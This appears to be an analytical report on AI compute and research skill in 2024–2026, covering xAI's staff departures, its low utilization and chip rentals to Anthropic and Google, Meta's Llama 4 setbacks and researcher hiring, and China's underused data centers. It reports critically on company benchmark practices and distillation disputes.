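Kosic left in 2024, and Szegedy and Babuschkin in 2025. Most of the others left within a few weeks of each other in early 2026. By mid-March, nine of the 11 co-founders had gone, along with about a dozen senior engineers, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*. Pohlen left weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office job. xAI reportedly paused the project.

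Musk wrote that month that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He described the departures as part of a planned reorganization, saying that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. But he was also searching rejected job applications for promising candidates, and he publicly apologized to people xAI had turned down. The last two co-founders also left. JawaPos' *SpaceX Kerahkan Insinyur Starlink dan Starship untuk Percepat Grok* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, states that all 11 had left by the end of June.

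xAI's pre-training team had fewer than five people in mid-May 2026, down from more than 20 a year earlier, according to Grace Kay's investigation for The Information, *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It* (2026). Huxiu's *合计700亿美元：SpaceX正将算力基础转化为现金机器* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kay's findings, attributes these numbers to one person with knowledge of the matter. A single anonymous source is weak evidence for exact numbers, and xAI was reorganizing, so it may have moved some people to teams with other names. Still, a decline fits everything else known about the period.

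Grok Code, xAI's programming product, had at least four leaders within months. Huxiu also relays that an employee moving data accidentally deleted training material for it, which set the team back two to three weeks.

Cause and effect are harder to establish. Insiders blamed burnout and Musk's management style for the departures, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*, but engineers were also frustrated that Grok trailed its rivals in programming. Musk conceded in March that Grok was "currently behind in coding". If people left partly because the models were falling behind, the loss of staff was a result of the decline as well as a cause.

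### What the 11% figure measured

By May 2026 the press had also reported that, according to an internal memo, xAI's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was about 11%. The company had around 500,000 GPUs at the time. A researcher at a rival firm told The Information that the 11% figure was "appallingly low", and especially surprising because xAI had a reputation for setting up its chips the way Nvidia recommends.

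A cluster in which every GPU is busy can have an MFU of 11%, because MFU does not measure occupancy, the share of chips with a job. Many readers wrongly took the number to mean that nine out of ten chips stood idle, an error that also appears in the headline of Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*.

A company-wide average can confuse low occupancy with low MFU. If xAI divided all its useful training arithmetic by the combined peak capacity of every chip it owned, it would get about 11% from an occupancy of 30% and an MFU of 37%, or from an occupancy of 100% and an MFU of 11%. In the first case, the company has good engineers but too few experiments worth running, while in the second it has plenty of work but bad engineering. Chips serving Grok's users would also lower the average, even though they were doing something useful.

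xAI's 11% should be compared with the roughly 40% that good competitors reach. By that measure, xAI was getting a little over a quarter of the useful arithmetic that a good competitor would have got from the same chips. But 500,000 GPUs at 11% do as much useful arithmetic as about 137,500 at 40%, so xAI still had the equivalent of a very large, well-run cluster.

Even this may be too harsh on xAI. Wccftech compares xAI with 43% at Meta and 46% at Google, which match the figures the two companies published for single pre-training runs, Llama 3 and PaLM. Developers tend to publish their better results. A company-wide average also includes small experiments and reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating answers and the chips wait for data from memory. Meta's and Google's company-wide averages are probably lower than 43% and 46%, though neither is public.

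### Renting the chips to competitors

In May 2026 SpaceX began renting the first cluster, now called Colossus 1, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The terms appeared on May 20 in SpaceX's S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. In the passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX says it can use its compute for its own models while also selling "select compute capacity" to others. SpaceX signed a second large agreement, with Google, on June 5. Huxiu describes that agreement's terms, drawing on the regulatory filing.

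| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Full rate | July 2026 to May 2029 | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Capacity | At Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, with processors and memory |
| Notice to cancel | 90 days | 90 days, after December 31, 2026 |

Google's payment works out at about $11 per GPU-hour. At that price, a company that gets little from its own chips gives up a lot of money by not renting them out. A buyer that has overestimated its own abilities can therefore rent its chips to someone who can use them, and get revenue instead of a model. A government that wanted a national AI industry would not consider that a success, but it would not have lost its investment either.

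The rental doesn't prove that Anthropic was better at using the same machines for the same job. According to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026), Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, said the company would use Colossus for inference, which is easier to spread over a mixed cluster than training is. Part of Anthropic's advantage was demand for its model, since it had more customers than it could serve.

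SpaceX also had a financial motive, since it was about to go public and its AI unit was losing money. Before the terms were known, analysts at Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, estimated that renting out Colossus 1 could bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year, roughly enough to offset the unit's losses. A company with a good research team might have made the same deal.

### Mixed chips, distance and weak demand

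Mirae's analysts also gave a technical reason for the rental, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. xAI had built Colossus 1 quickly by installing whatever chips it could get, so the cluster held roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. The chips in a training job advance in step, so the faster GB200s had to wait for the H100s.

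This wastes capacity, but probably too little to explain an MFU of 11%. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, and a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast, so the whole cluster had the same peak speed as 250,000 H100s. If every GB200 slowed to the pace of an H100, the cluster would perform like 220,000 H100s, a loss of 12%. A team that would otherwise reach an MFU of 40% would drop to about 35%. The team could avoid most of this loss by running separate jobs on the GB200s.

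The mixture also doesn't explain the low utilization in the rest of the fleet. Colossus 1 held fewer than half of xAI's 500,000 GPUs. If the 11% was an average over all of them, the other 280,000 would have averaged less than 20% even if Colossus 1 had done no useful arithmetic. Colossus 2 is much more uniform, but its chips were new, and software for new chips takes time to mature. The Beam team reported 21% on B300s, which suggests that part of xAI's problem was common.

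*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a different account, which Bloomberg's sources gave in June. SpaceX had planned to train its next model on three sites at once. When its engineers tried to connect Colossus 1 to two campuses more than ten miles away, they ran into delays in sending data between machines (latency), which the aging network at Colossus 1 made worse. SpaceX decided that it would gain more by renting out the site than by fixing it.

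Distance alone can't have been the obstacle. Light in a glass fiber covers ten miles in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while one step in a large training run takes several seconds. GPUs exchange data many times within a step, but engineers can keep most of that traffic inside each site and send only combined results between sites, much as Meta's engineers kept the heaviest traffic inside single servers. Google already trains models across several data centers. Joining sites is hard because it requires the right network equipment and software that few people know how to write. So the latency explanation is largely about skill. It also concerns a plan for one very large run, and does little to explain why ordinary jobs inside one building would have been inefficient.

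Weak demand for Grok is the third explanation. Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1 jer nije mogao riješiti probleme* reports that monthly downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April. Part of the drop occurred because a controversy over sexualized images had inflated the January figure. Daily users fell less, from 13.9 million to 12.2 million. By early July, the app had 28% fewer daily users than in April, according to data from the research firm Apptopia in PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026).

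Low demand, partly the result of a weaker model, explains why xAI had chips to spare for inference. It doesn't explain why xAI, which had fallen behind, chose not to use those chips for research. Its pre-training team of five may have been too small to design enough experiments to fill 200,000 GPUs, but SpaceX's need for revenue would explain the choice equally well.

All three explanations are probably partly true. Two of them resulted from decisions that more experienced planners might have made differently, and xAI bought mixed chips in the same rush that had brought it to the frontier so early.

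### Cursor and the new Grok models

Musk planned to rebuild by bringing in expertise from other companies. Early in 2026 he told staff that he wanted Mistral, a French AI developer, to handle pre-training and Cursor, the American maker of a popular AI programming tool, to handle post-training. Mistral's executives visited in April, but the talks ended within weeks. Devendra Chaplot, an early Mistral engineer, joined xAI and left after about a month.

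xAI had hired two Cursor employees by March. In April SpaceX gave Cursor access to its clusters to train Cursor's own model, and obtained an option to either buy the company for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion. SpaceX agreed to the purchase in June and completed it in August, paying in shares. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion the previous November.

SpaceX also moved some of its own engineers to AI work. Musk said in June that several dozen of the best engineers from Starlink, its satellite internet service, and Starship, its largest rocket, were spending most of their time on AI, and he gave them much of the credit for faster progress. Probably few of them had long experience training language models. If Musk is right, excellent general engineers can fill part of the gap fairly quickly, at least on problems involving software and machines. But he offered no measurements, and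 he was praising his own staff a few weeks after selling shares in the company.

Three models then became available: Grok 4.5 on July 9, Grok 4.6 on August 12 and Grok 4.7 in late September. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gives Grok 4.6 a score of 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 63, and Claude Fable 5, at 62, scored higher. On the same version of the index, Grok 4.5 scored 56 and Grok 4.3 scored 38.

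A gain of 23 points is very large, though the index may overstate Grok's ability somewhat because it gives a lot of weight to agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task with tools. Grok 4.6 did best on this kind of work. On one such test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, it matched the leaders with 88.4%. On the harder version 3.0, it scored 26%, against roughly 34% for the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the company's own figures in The Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With Focus On Agentic AI*. A test that has become too easy hides differences between models. SpaceXAI had caught up on the standard measure but was still somewhat behind on difficult programming.

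### Sources of the improvement

Most of the gain arrived in one step, with Grok 4.5, and several things changed in that step at once.

| | Grok 4.3 to 4.5 | Grok 4.5 to 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the index | 18 points | 5 points |
| Training | New base model | Longer additional training, better optimizer |
| Data | Cursor's data, stricter filtering | Model-generated data, examples rewritten by Grok 4.5 |
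| People | Cursor, Starlink and Starship engineers join | Same teams |
| Chips | Tens of thousands of GB300s | No reported change |

The number of chips is the easiest factor to judge. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 mainly on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, according to The News International's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*. The company had owned several times that many GPUs when its models were at their weakest, and it recovered after it had started renting out a large part of its capacity, so its problem can't have been too few chips. Better chips may have helped, since a uniform cluster of new GPUs avoids the problems of Colossus 1, and a GB300 does far more arithmetic than an H100. SpaceXAI still needed a big cluster of some kind to train Grok 4.5.

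Cursor brought both people and data, and their effects are difficult to separate. Its users accept, reject and correct an AI's changes to real software all day, which produces training data of a kind that AI developers can't buy on the open market. Musk said the new model had learned partly from this data. If the data mattered a great deal, one would expect Grok to be strong in agentic tasks, as it is. But someone had to filter the data, mix it with other text and design the post-training around it, and xAI's earlier team had not managed to produce a competitive model for programming.

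Kay reported, citing six people involved, that xAI had tried to use Anthropic's technology to develop its own products. For months it trained its programming model directly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic cut off access in January 2026, but some xAI engineers continued through personal accounts and an intermediary, Blackbox AI, as late as mid-May, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* and Huxiu. Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called the practice common in the industry.

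The timing makes it possible that Grok 4.5 benefited, because it was already in private testing by the end of June. But distillation alone was clearly not enough, since xAI had been doing it for months by January and Grok was still behind in programming in March. Some of the benefit of Cursor's data could also be indirect distillation. Cursor lets its users choose models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so records of their sessions may well contain a good deal of code that those models wrote.

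The smaller step is more informative because fewer things changed. SpaceXAI gained five points in about a month with the same teams and, as far as is known, the same hardware. It trained Grok 4.6 for longer and used Grok 4.5 to rewrite the training examples. It then used models to find and remove the faulty ones. This is the kind of ordinary recipe work the company had been short of people to do.

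Purchased skill and purchased data look like the main causes, with some unknown contribution from distillation. We can't tell from the evidence how much each contributed, because the company rebuilt its team, software, data and cluster in the same half-year, and there is no comparison in which only one of them changed.

SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on capital investment in AI in the third quarter of 2026, according to CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. At that rate, the $60 billion price of Cursor equals about 11 months of spending on data centers and chips. That price also included a successful product, so it was not for expertise alone. Meta had tried to hire researchers individually, but few companies could afford either approach.

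### Position at the end of 2026

Grok's recovery has slowed since the summer. When Grok 4.7 came out in September, Musk pointed to a ranking that put SpaceXAI third in agentic programming, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. By then the company had missed his June target of releasing a model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*.

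On November 10, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had finished pre-training and was in reinforcement learning, and that a limited release was planned for later that week. He gave no date for a general release. Asked how the model compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, he answered "Not as good", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. With help from the Starlink team, his engineers had replaced two widely used software packages, JAX and SGLang, with their own code in C and C++. They also had to clean up much of the data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers.

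Writing everything from scratch may eventually raise utilization, which had been xAI's main weakness. In the meantime, the company gives up software that thousands of other engineers have tested. Musk acknowledged that the rewrite had taken extra time. The rewrite will be hard to judge until outsiders can test the result.

The rental business has grown faster than the models have improved. SpaceX's computing capacity reached 1.7 gigawatts in September 2026, up from 0.6 a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. Its AI unit took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, mostly from renting out compute. Musk had called the Anthropic agreement short-term and said SpaceX might need the capacity back, but the two companies expanded the agreement instead. Anthropic's payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's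 AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Anthropic can give 90 days' notice once minimum terms run out in early 2027.

SpaceX's own flagship model, Grok 5, is late. It was already in training at Colossus 2 in May, according to the S-1, but in November Musk still expected it to take two or three months to surpass Opus 5.5. Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, the day before his forecast.

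## Meta: hiring new researchers after Llama 4

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also had far more chips than the quality of its models would suggest. Its case is easier to interpret than xAI's because in mid-2025 it changed the leaders of its AI research but kept its chief executive, its source of funding and most of its engineers. It also kept adding chips, though, so comparing its models before and after the change doesn't isolate the effect of the new leaders.

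### Meta's compute in 2024 and 2025

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2024 that the company would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, or the equivalent of almost 600,000 counting its other GPUs. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought about 150,000 of Nvidia's chips of that generation in 2023 and 224,000 in 2024, which fits the first figure. Epoch AI listed Meta in 2024 among four companies that each held the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s. Zuckerberg set a target of more than 1.3 million GPUs for the end of 2025. Meta's capital spending rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, though this also paid for buildings, power and ordinary servers.

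The team behind Llama, Meta's family of language models, could use only some of Meta's GPUs, because many were needed to choose which posts, videos and advertisements to show users. But Zuckerberg told investors in October 2024 that Meta was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100 GPUs.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard dispute

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025, and described a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. Each compute figure below is the product of 6, the number of parameters used per token, and the number of training tokens.

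| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Behemoth | About 2 trillion | 288 billion | About 30 trillion | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Behemoth took more compute than the largest Llama 3 model, but only about half of 10²⁶ FLOP, a level Grok 3 had passed two months earlier. Meta reported 390 trillion useful operations per second from each of 32,000 GPUs. That was close to the rate per GPU it had achieved with Llama 3 on half as many chips, so its engineers could still run a very large job. But they gained little speed from training Behemoth at a lower numerical precision. An H100 can in theory work twice as fast at that precision, and measured against that higher peak, Behemoth's model FLOPs utilization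 was only about 20%.

Maverick initially ranked second on LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of the site that appeared later that month, counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested there before the launch. Picking the best of 27 equally good models raises the score by about two standard errors through luck alone. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, told the Financial Times after leaving that the results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different versions for different tests.

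The downloadable models did badly on long documents, even though Meta had advertised their ability to handle them. On Fiction.LiveBench, a test of understanding long stories, Maverick scored about 28% at 120,000 tokens and Scout about 16%, compared with about 91% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Meta never released Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. By July, according to The New York Times, the teams had stopped running new tests on it.

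### Wrong bets, poor organization or too little skill

The most specific technical account comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI data centers. It blamed several decisions, starting with the design of Behemoth's attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to interpret the current one. Full attention takes a great deal of computation on long texts, so Meta split the text into blocks and limited many of the model's layers to attention within a block. A token at the start of a block then had little access to the words just before it. This is especially harmful for reasoning, where a model may write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps across several blocks.

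Meta also changed how Behemoth assigned tokens to its sub-networks, called experts. At first, each expert selected the tokens it would process, which spreads the work evenly during training. But a model generates its answers one token at a time, so an expert can't select from tokens that don't exist yet. Partway through the run, Meta switched to selecting experts for each token. It also changed its main source of web text during the run and had trouble cleaning the new data. Changes like these make it hard to tell which decision caused a bad result, and a team can't easily undo them after using 10²⁵ FLOP.

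SemiAnalysis relied on unnamed sources, and Meta has not published a post-mortem, so outsiders cannot tell how much each decision harmed Llama 4. LeCun made almost the opposite complaint, that the Llama team had ignored new ideas from Meta's research laboratory in favor of safe, proven ones. He had founded that laboratory and had an interest in defending it. Both accounts could be right if the team chose conventional goals and then improvised on the details. Meta was certainly late to reasoning models. OpenAI had shown a model trained to reason at length in September 2024, and Llama 4 launched without a reasoning model.

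Meta had plenty of skilled staff in the ordinary sense. Several hundred people had contributed to Llama 3, and its training record was among the best of any developer. In October 2025 the company cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, arguing in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. A company short of competent engineers would be unlikely to make these cuts.

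Business Insider found in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper had left Meta, and some of them had founded Mistral. Meta seems to have lacked people with both the research judgement and the authority to settle arguments about the training recipe. This was a narrow shortage of skill that a few hundred more capable engineers would not have fixed. Poor organization made it worse, as SemiAnalysis also described rival research directions that nobody firmly chose between.

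### The price of new researchers

In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Lushbinary's *Meta Muse Spark Developer Guide* gives the price as $14.3 billion. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and led a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division's first recruits came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became its chief scientist.

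Reports of the pay varied widely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but one of the researchers who moved called this "fake news". The New York Times described an offer of about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had turned down half as much. The Wall Street Journal reported an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines, that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Such packages consist largely of shares and often depend on the researcher's performance or on their staying at the company, so the headline figures are upper limits.

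Such pay was small next to Meta's spending on data centers. Meta's capital spending was $72 billion in 2025, and Deitke's whole four-year package equals about 30 hours of spending at that rate. Meta had hired more than 50 people for the new division by August. If 50 of them had each received as much as Deitke, which is very unlikely, they would have cost $3.1 billion a year, or about 4% of capital spending. The Scale investment equals ten weeks of capital spending, but it also bought a share of a working business. SpaceX later paid about four times that amount for Cursor.

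Pay is also a hint of how easily compute replaces skill. Suppose a buyer adds chips much faster than people and pays each input what it contributes. In the production function with compute and skilled labor as inputs, the people's share of total spending then grows if the elasticity of substitution is below 1 and shrinks if it is above 1. Meta's capital spending rose by 84% in 2025. In May of that year, Reuters reported that OpenAI's top researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year and that Google DeepMind had offered some people $20 million. Deitke's $62.5 million a year was three to six times as much. Pay for a handful of the best-known researchers therefore rose faster than spending on hardware, as one would expect if chips and top skill were complements.

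The bids show that a company with a huge stock of chips still expected to gain a lot from one more good researcher. But they are weak evidence, because a few rich companies were bidding against each other for people they also wanted to keep from rivals. We can also infer little about pay across the whole staff from offers to stars, and famous researchers don't necessarily have good research judgement.

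Money did not always attract researchers to Meta or keep them there. Wired reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines and that none had accepted by the end of July, though Tulloch joined in October. Several recruits left Meta within weeks, two of them to return to OpenAI. A government that offers civil-service salaries would be competing for the same people.

### Muse Spark and the value of a better recipe

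The new division's first model, Muse Spark, appeared on April 8, 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) says that the company rebuilt its pre-training over nine months and can now reach Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Meta credits changes in model architecture, optimization and data selection. VentureBeat attributed the saving to "thought compression", but Meta uses that term for a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model learns to solve problems with fewer reasoning tokens.

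The financial value of a tenfold gain depends on how a developer uses it. Meta reported 2.38 million GPU-hours for training Maverick. Training an equally good model with a tenth of that would save about 2.1 million GPU-hours, or some $6 million at an illustrative $3 an hour, which is less than a year's pay for one star researcher. But a developer that wants the best possible model would apply the new recipe to its largest cluster. Matching 100,000 GPUs running the new recipe would take a million running the old one. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the extra 900,000 chips would cost $27 billion before any buildings or power, almost twice the price of the Scale stake. A better recipe is therefore worth far more to an organization that already owns a large cluster.

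Meta's claim needs some discounting. Its researchers fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so the result may not hold at full size. The comparison also covers only pre-training. Maverick was a weak baseline, and Muse Spark came out a year later. On Ho's central guess, a tenfold gain in a year means only that Meta kept pace with the field, though at the slow end of Ho's range it would equal more than three years of progress. Meta also says its recipe is significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, but these probably don't include the unreleased base models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

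Nobody outside Meta can check the figure. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data or methods. Some of the improvement may have come from other developers' models. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the new division was using open-weight models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba in training.

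Muse Glimmer, a small model that anyone can download, is better evidence that Meta's methods improved. Released in August 2026, it has 30 billion parameters and scores 35 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 14 for Maverick with its 400 billion, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Muse Glimmer reasons before it answers and Maverick does not, which accounts for part of the difference. The result confirms that the improvement was large, but not that Meta's methods became the best, since Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scores 38 with 27 billion parameters.

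### Four releases in five months

Muse Spark first scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index, fourth among developers' models (*Muse Spark*, 2026). The leading models, from OpenAI and Google, scored 57. Meta then released updates quickly. Artificial Analysis changed its index in August, so scores from before and after the change are in separate columns and can't be compared.

| Model | Release | Index in early August 2026 | Index from mid-August 2026 |
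|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | | 14 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 43 | |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 51 | |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 54 | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | | 61 |
| Best rival at the time | | 61 | 66 |

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), the source of the early-August scores, put Meta level with SpaceXAI in third place among American developers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.3 then matched Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at $0.55 per task against their $0.94 and $0.95. The low cost was partly a commercial choice, since Zuckerberg had promised "aggressive pricing", according to Weiss (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had taken the lead a day earlier, scoring 66 in Artificial Analysis' tests. Within a year and a half of Llama 4, Meta had gone from far behind the leader to about five points behind,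 but its rivals kept improving.

The new leaders probably mattered a great deal, because Meta already had hundreds of thousands of GPUs when it made Llama 4, and most of that project's failures were errors of judgement. The first strong model came nine months after the new researchers arrived in the summer of 2025. But they may not deserve all the credit, because over the same period Meta's computing capacity grew, reasoning methods became widely known, and the company reorganized. By April 2026 it had also set up a second AI unit under the executive Maher Saba to build a "data engine" for its models, which many observers took as a hedge against Wang's division, according to Fortune (2026). The case doesn't show that the same people would have done as well with a small cluster.

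### The gap in November 2026

Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12, 2026. Muse Wonder scores 44 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The scores are comparable because both date from November, after version 5 replaced the older index. Artificial Analysis had not scored Muse Wonder Full, so Meta's best result could be higher than 44.

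The gap grew from five points in September to 21, but the change of version probably explains much of the increase, since it also widened the gap for the best open-weight model. Version 5 gives more than half its weight to coding and long tasks with tools, and in April Meta had named coding and long agentic tasks as Muse Spark's weak areas. When version 5 appeared in late October, Muse Wonder was 14 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. The other seven points came from a model that Anthropic released four weeks after Meta's.

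The two models also used very different amounts of computing power during the test. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task and Muse Wonder $6.95. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to compute, but a model that works longer on each task usually scores higher. Meta does much better among cheap models. Muse Ember, released in November, matches Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36 points for a third of the cost per task. On one test of factual knowledge, however, Muse Ember answered only 21% of questions correctly, against 35% for Haiku.

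After 17 months of hiring and more than $100 billion of capital spending, Meta still trailed the leading models. It is harder to tell whether Meta still lacks skill, because it has not published how much compute it used to train Muse Wonder. A score of 44 could come from an excellent training recipe with modest compute or a mediocre recipe with an enormous amount.

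## China: idle data centers and DeepSeek in the same years

Meta and xAI both had large clusters before they ran short of research skill. In China, since 2023, some organizations have lacked expertise while others have lacked chips. Local governments and inexperienced companies built hundreds of AI data centers and struggled to find uses for them. Meanwhile DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, trained one of the world's best open-weight models on 2,048 GPUs, and its chief executive said it could not get the chips it wanted.

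### A boom led by newcomers

In March 2025, Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review (*China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused*) that builders had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 of the new centers were running by the end of 2024. Many of the builders were new to AI. One project manager Chen interviewed had been a real-estate contractor until 2023.

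The central government had encouraged data centers through a 2021 program called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which aimed to turn poorer western provinces into hubs for storing and processing data. State-owned companies and private firms such as Huawei joined in, and speculators followed, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* Even counties took part. Dong'e, in Shandong, planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan (about $210 million), according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026).

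Liu Xihe, who wrote that commentary, blames the way China rewards local officials. The central government wants computing power that foreign sanctions can't cut off, and local officials have to show that they are helping. An AI data center suits them because they can point to its price, its number of racks and its opening ceremony. Their targets are therefore based on investment, racks and theoretical peak speed, while a company looking for compute cares about the stability of the cluster and the cost of a million tokens. In Liu's view, officials met their targets very well even when the centers they built were empty.

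### Where the 80% figure comes from

Chen wrote that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. The figure came from two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, and the article didn't explain how it was calculated. It was an upper limit and applied only to new capacity. By mid-2026 a broader version was circulating. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) quotes a JPMorgan report as estimating that up to 80% of all China's data centers might be idle. As Guancha points out, this estimate combines AI centers with ordinary ones that host websites and store files.

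A better-documented figure comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute. According to Huxiu, CAICT found that customers used 1.4 billion of the about 3.8 billion GPU-hours available at AI centers in 2025, or 36.8%. But about 434,000 chips can provide 3.8 billion GPU-hours in a year, and the Chinese market took more than 2.7 million AI chips in 2024 alone, according to industry data in CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). The 36.8% must therefore leave out most of the country's chips, probably including many that the big internet companies run for themselves.

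Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, put average GPU utilization in Chinese AI centers below 30%, according to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). Zhang multiplied the share of time the average GPU has a full load (half) by the speed it reaches relative to what it should (60%). The article concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on compute sit idle, but on Zhang's numbers only half the capacity has no work, and the other half runs slowly. Many readers of xAI's 11% figure also mistook slow GPUs for idle ones.

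Guancha lists five ways the industry defines utilization: the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of equipment that is switched on, the load on each GPU, the useful output of a training job, and the share of capacity that earns money. These measures can give very different figures for the same center. A center in western China with about 1,000 GPUs had filled less than half of its racks and used less than 30% of the capacity of its installed servers, so it was using less than 15% of the capacity the building could hold.

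The 80% figure is therefore believable for the worst centers but poor evidence about the country as a whole. It is safer to say that in 2025 the centers in CAICT's count had customers for a little over a third of their GPU-hours.

### Why the centers stayed empty

Weak demand hurt even the owners of good chips. Chen reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or from roughly $4.30 to $1.80 per GPU-hour. Skilled and unskilled owners face the same market price, so a drop this large suggests that owners had more chips than customers wanted to rent. Demand was weak partly because companies gave up training their own models. Of the 144 companies that registered with China's internet regulator in 2024 to develop language models, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training when Sixth Tone described the slump.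 DeepSeek contributed to this in January 2025 by releasing R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download and adapt.

Data centers in China were already idle four months before DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek can't have caused the whole problem. In September 2024, Light Reading's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) relayed Chinese media findings that the industry had built too much, overestimated demand and lacked the skills for complex AI work.

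The choice of chips also mattered a great deal. Guo (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, reports that centers with Nvidia chips or Huawei's Ascend chips have more customers than they can serve, while most centers with lesser brands are idle. Nvidia and Huawei offer a wide range of software for their chips. Customers who move a model to a lesser brand have to adapt the code, often with little help from the manufacturer, and the model may still run poorly. If unskilled operators had been the main problem, many Nvidia centers would probably be idle too. But the better operators may also have bought the better chips, so the comparison doesn't rule out that explanation.

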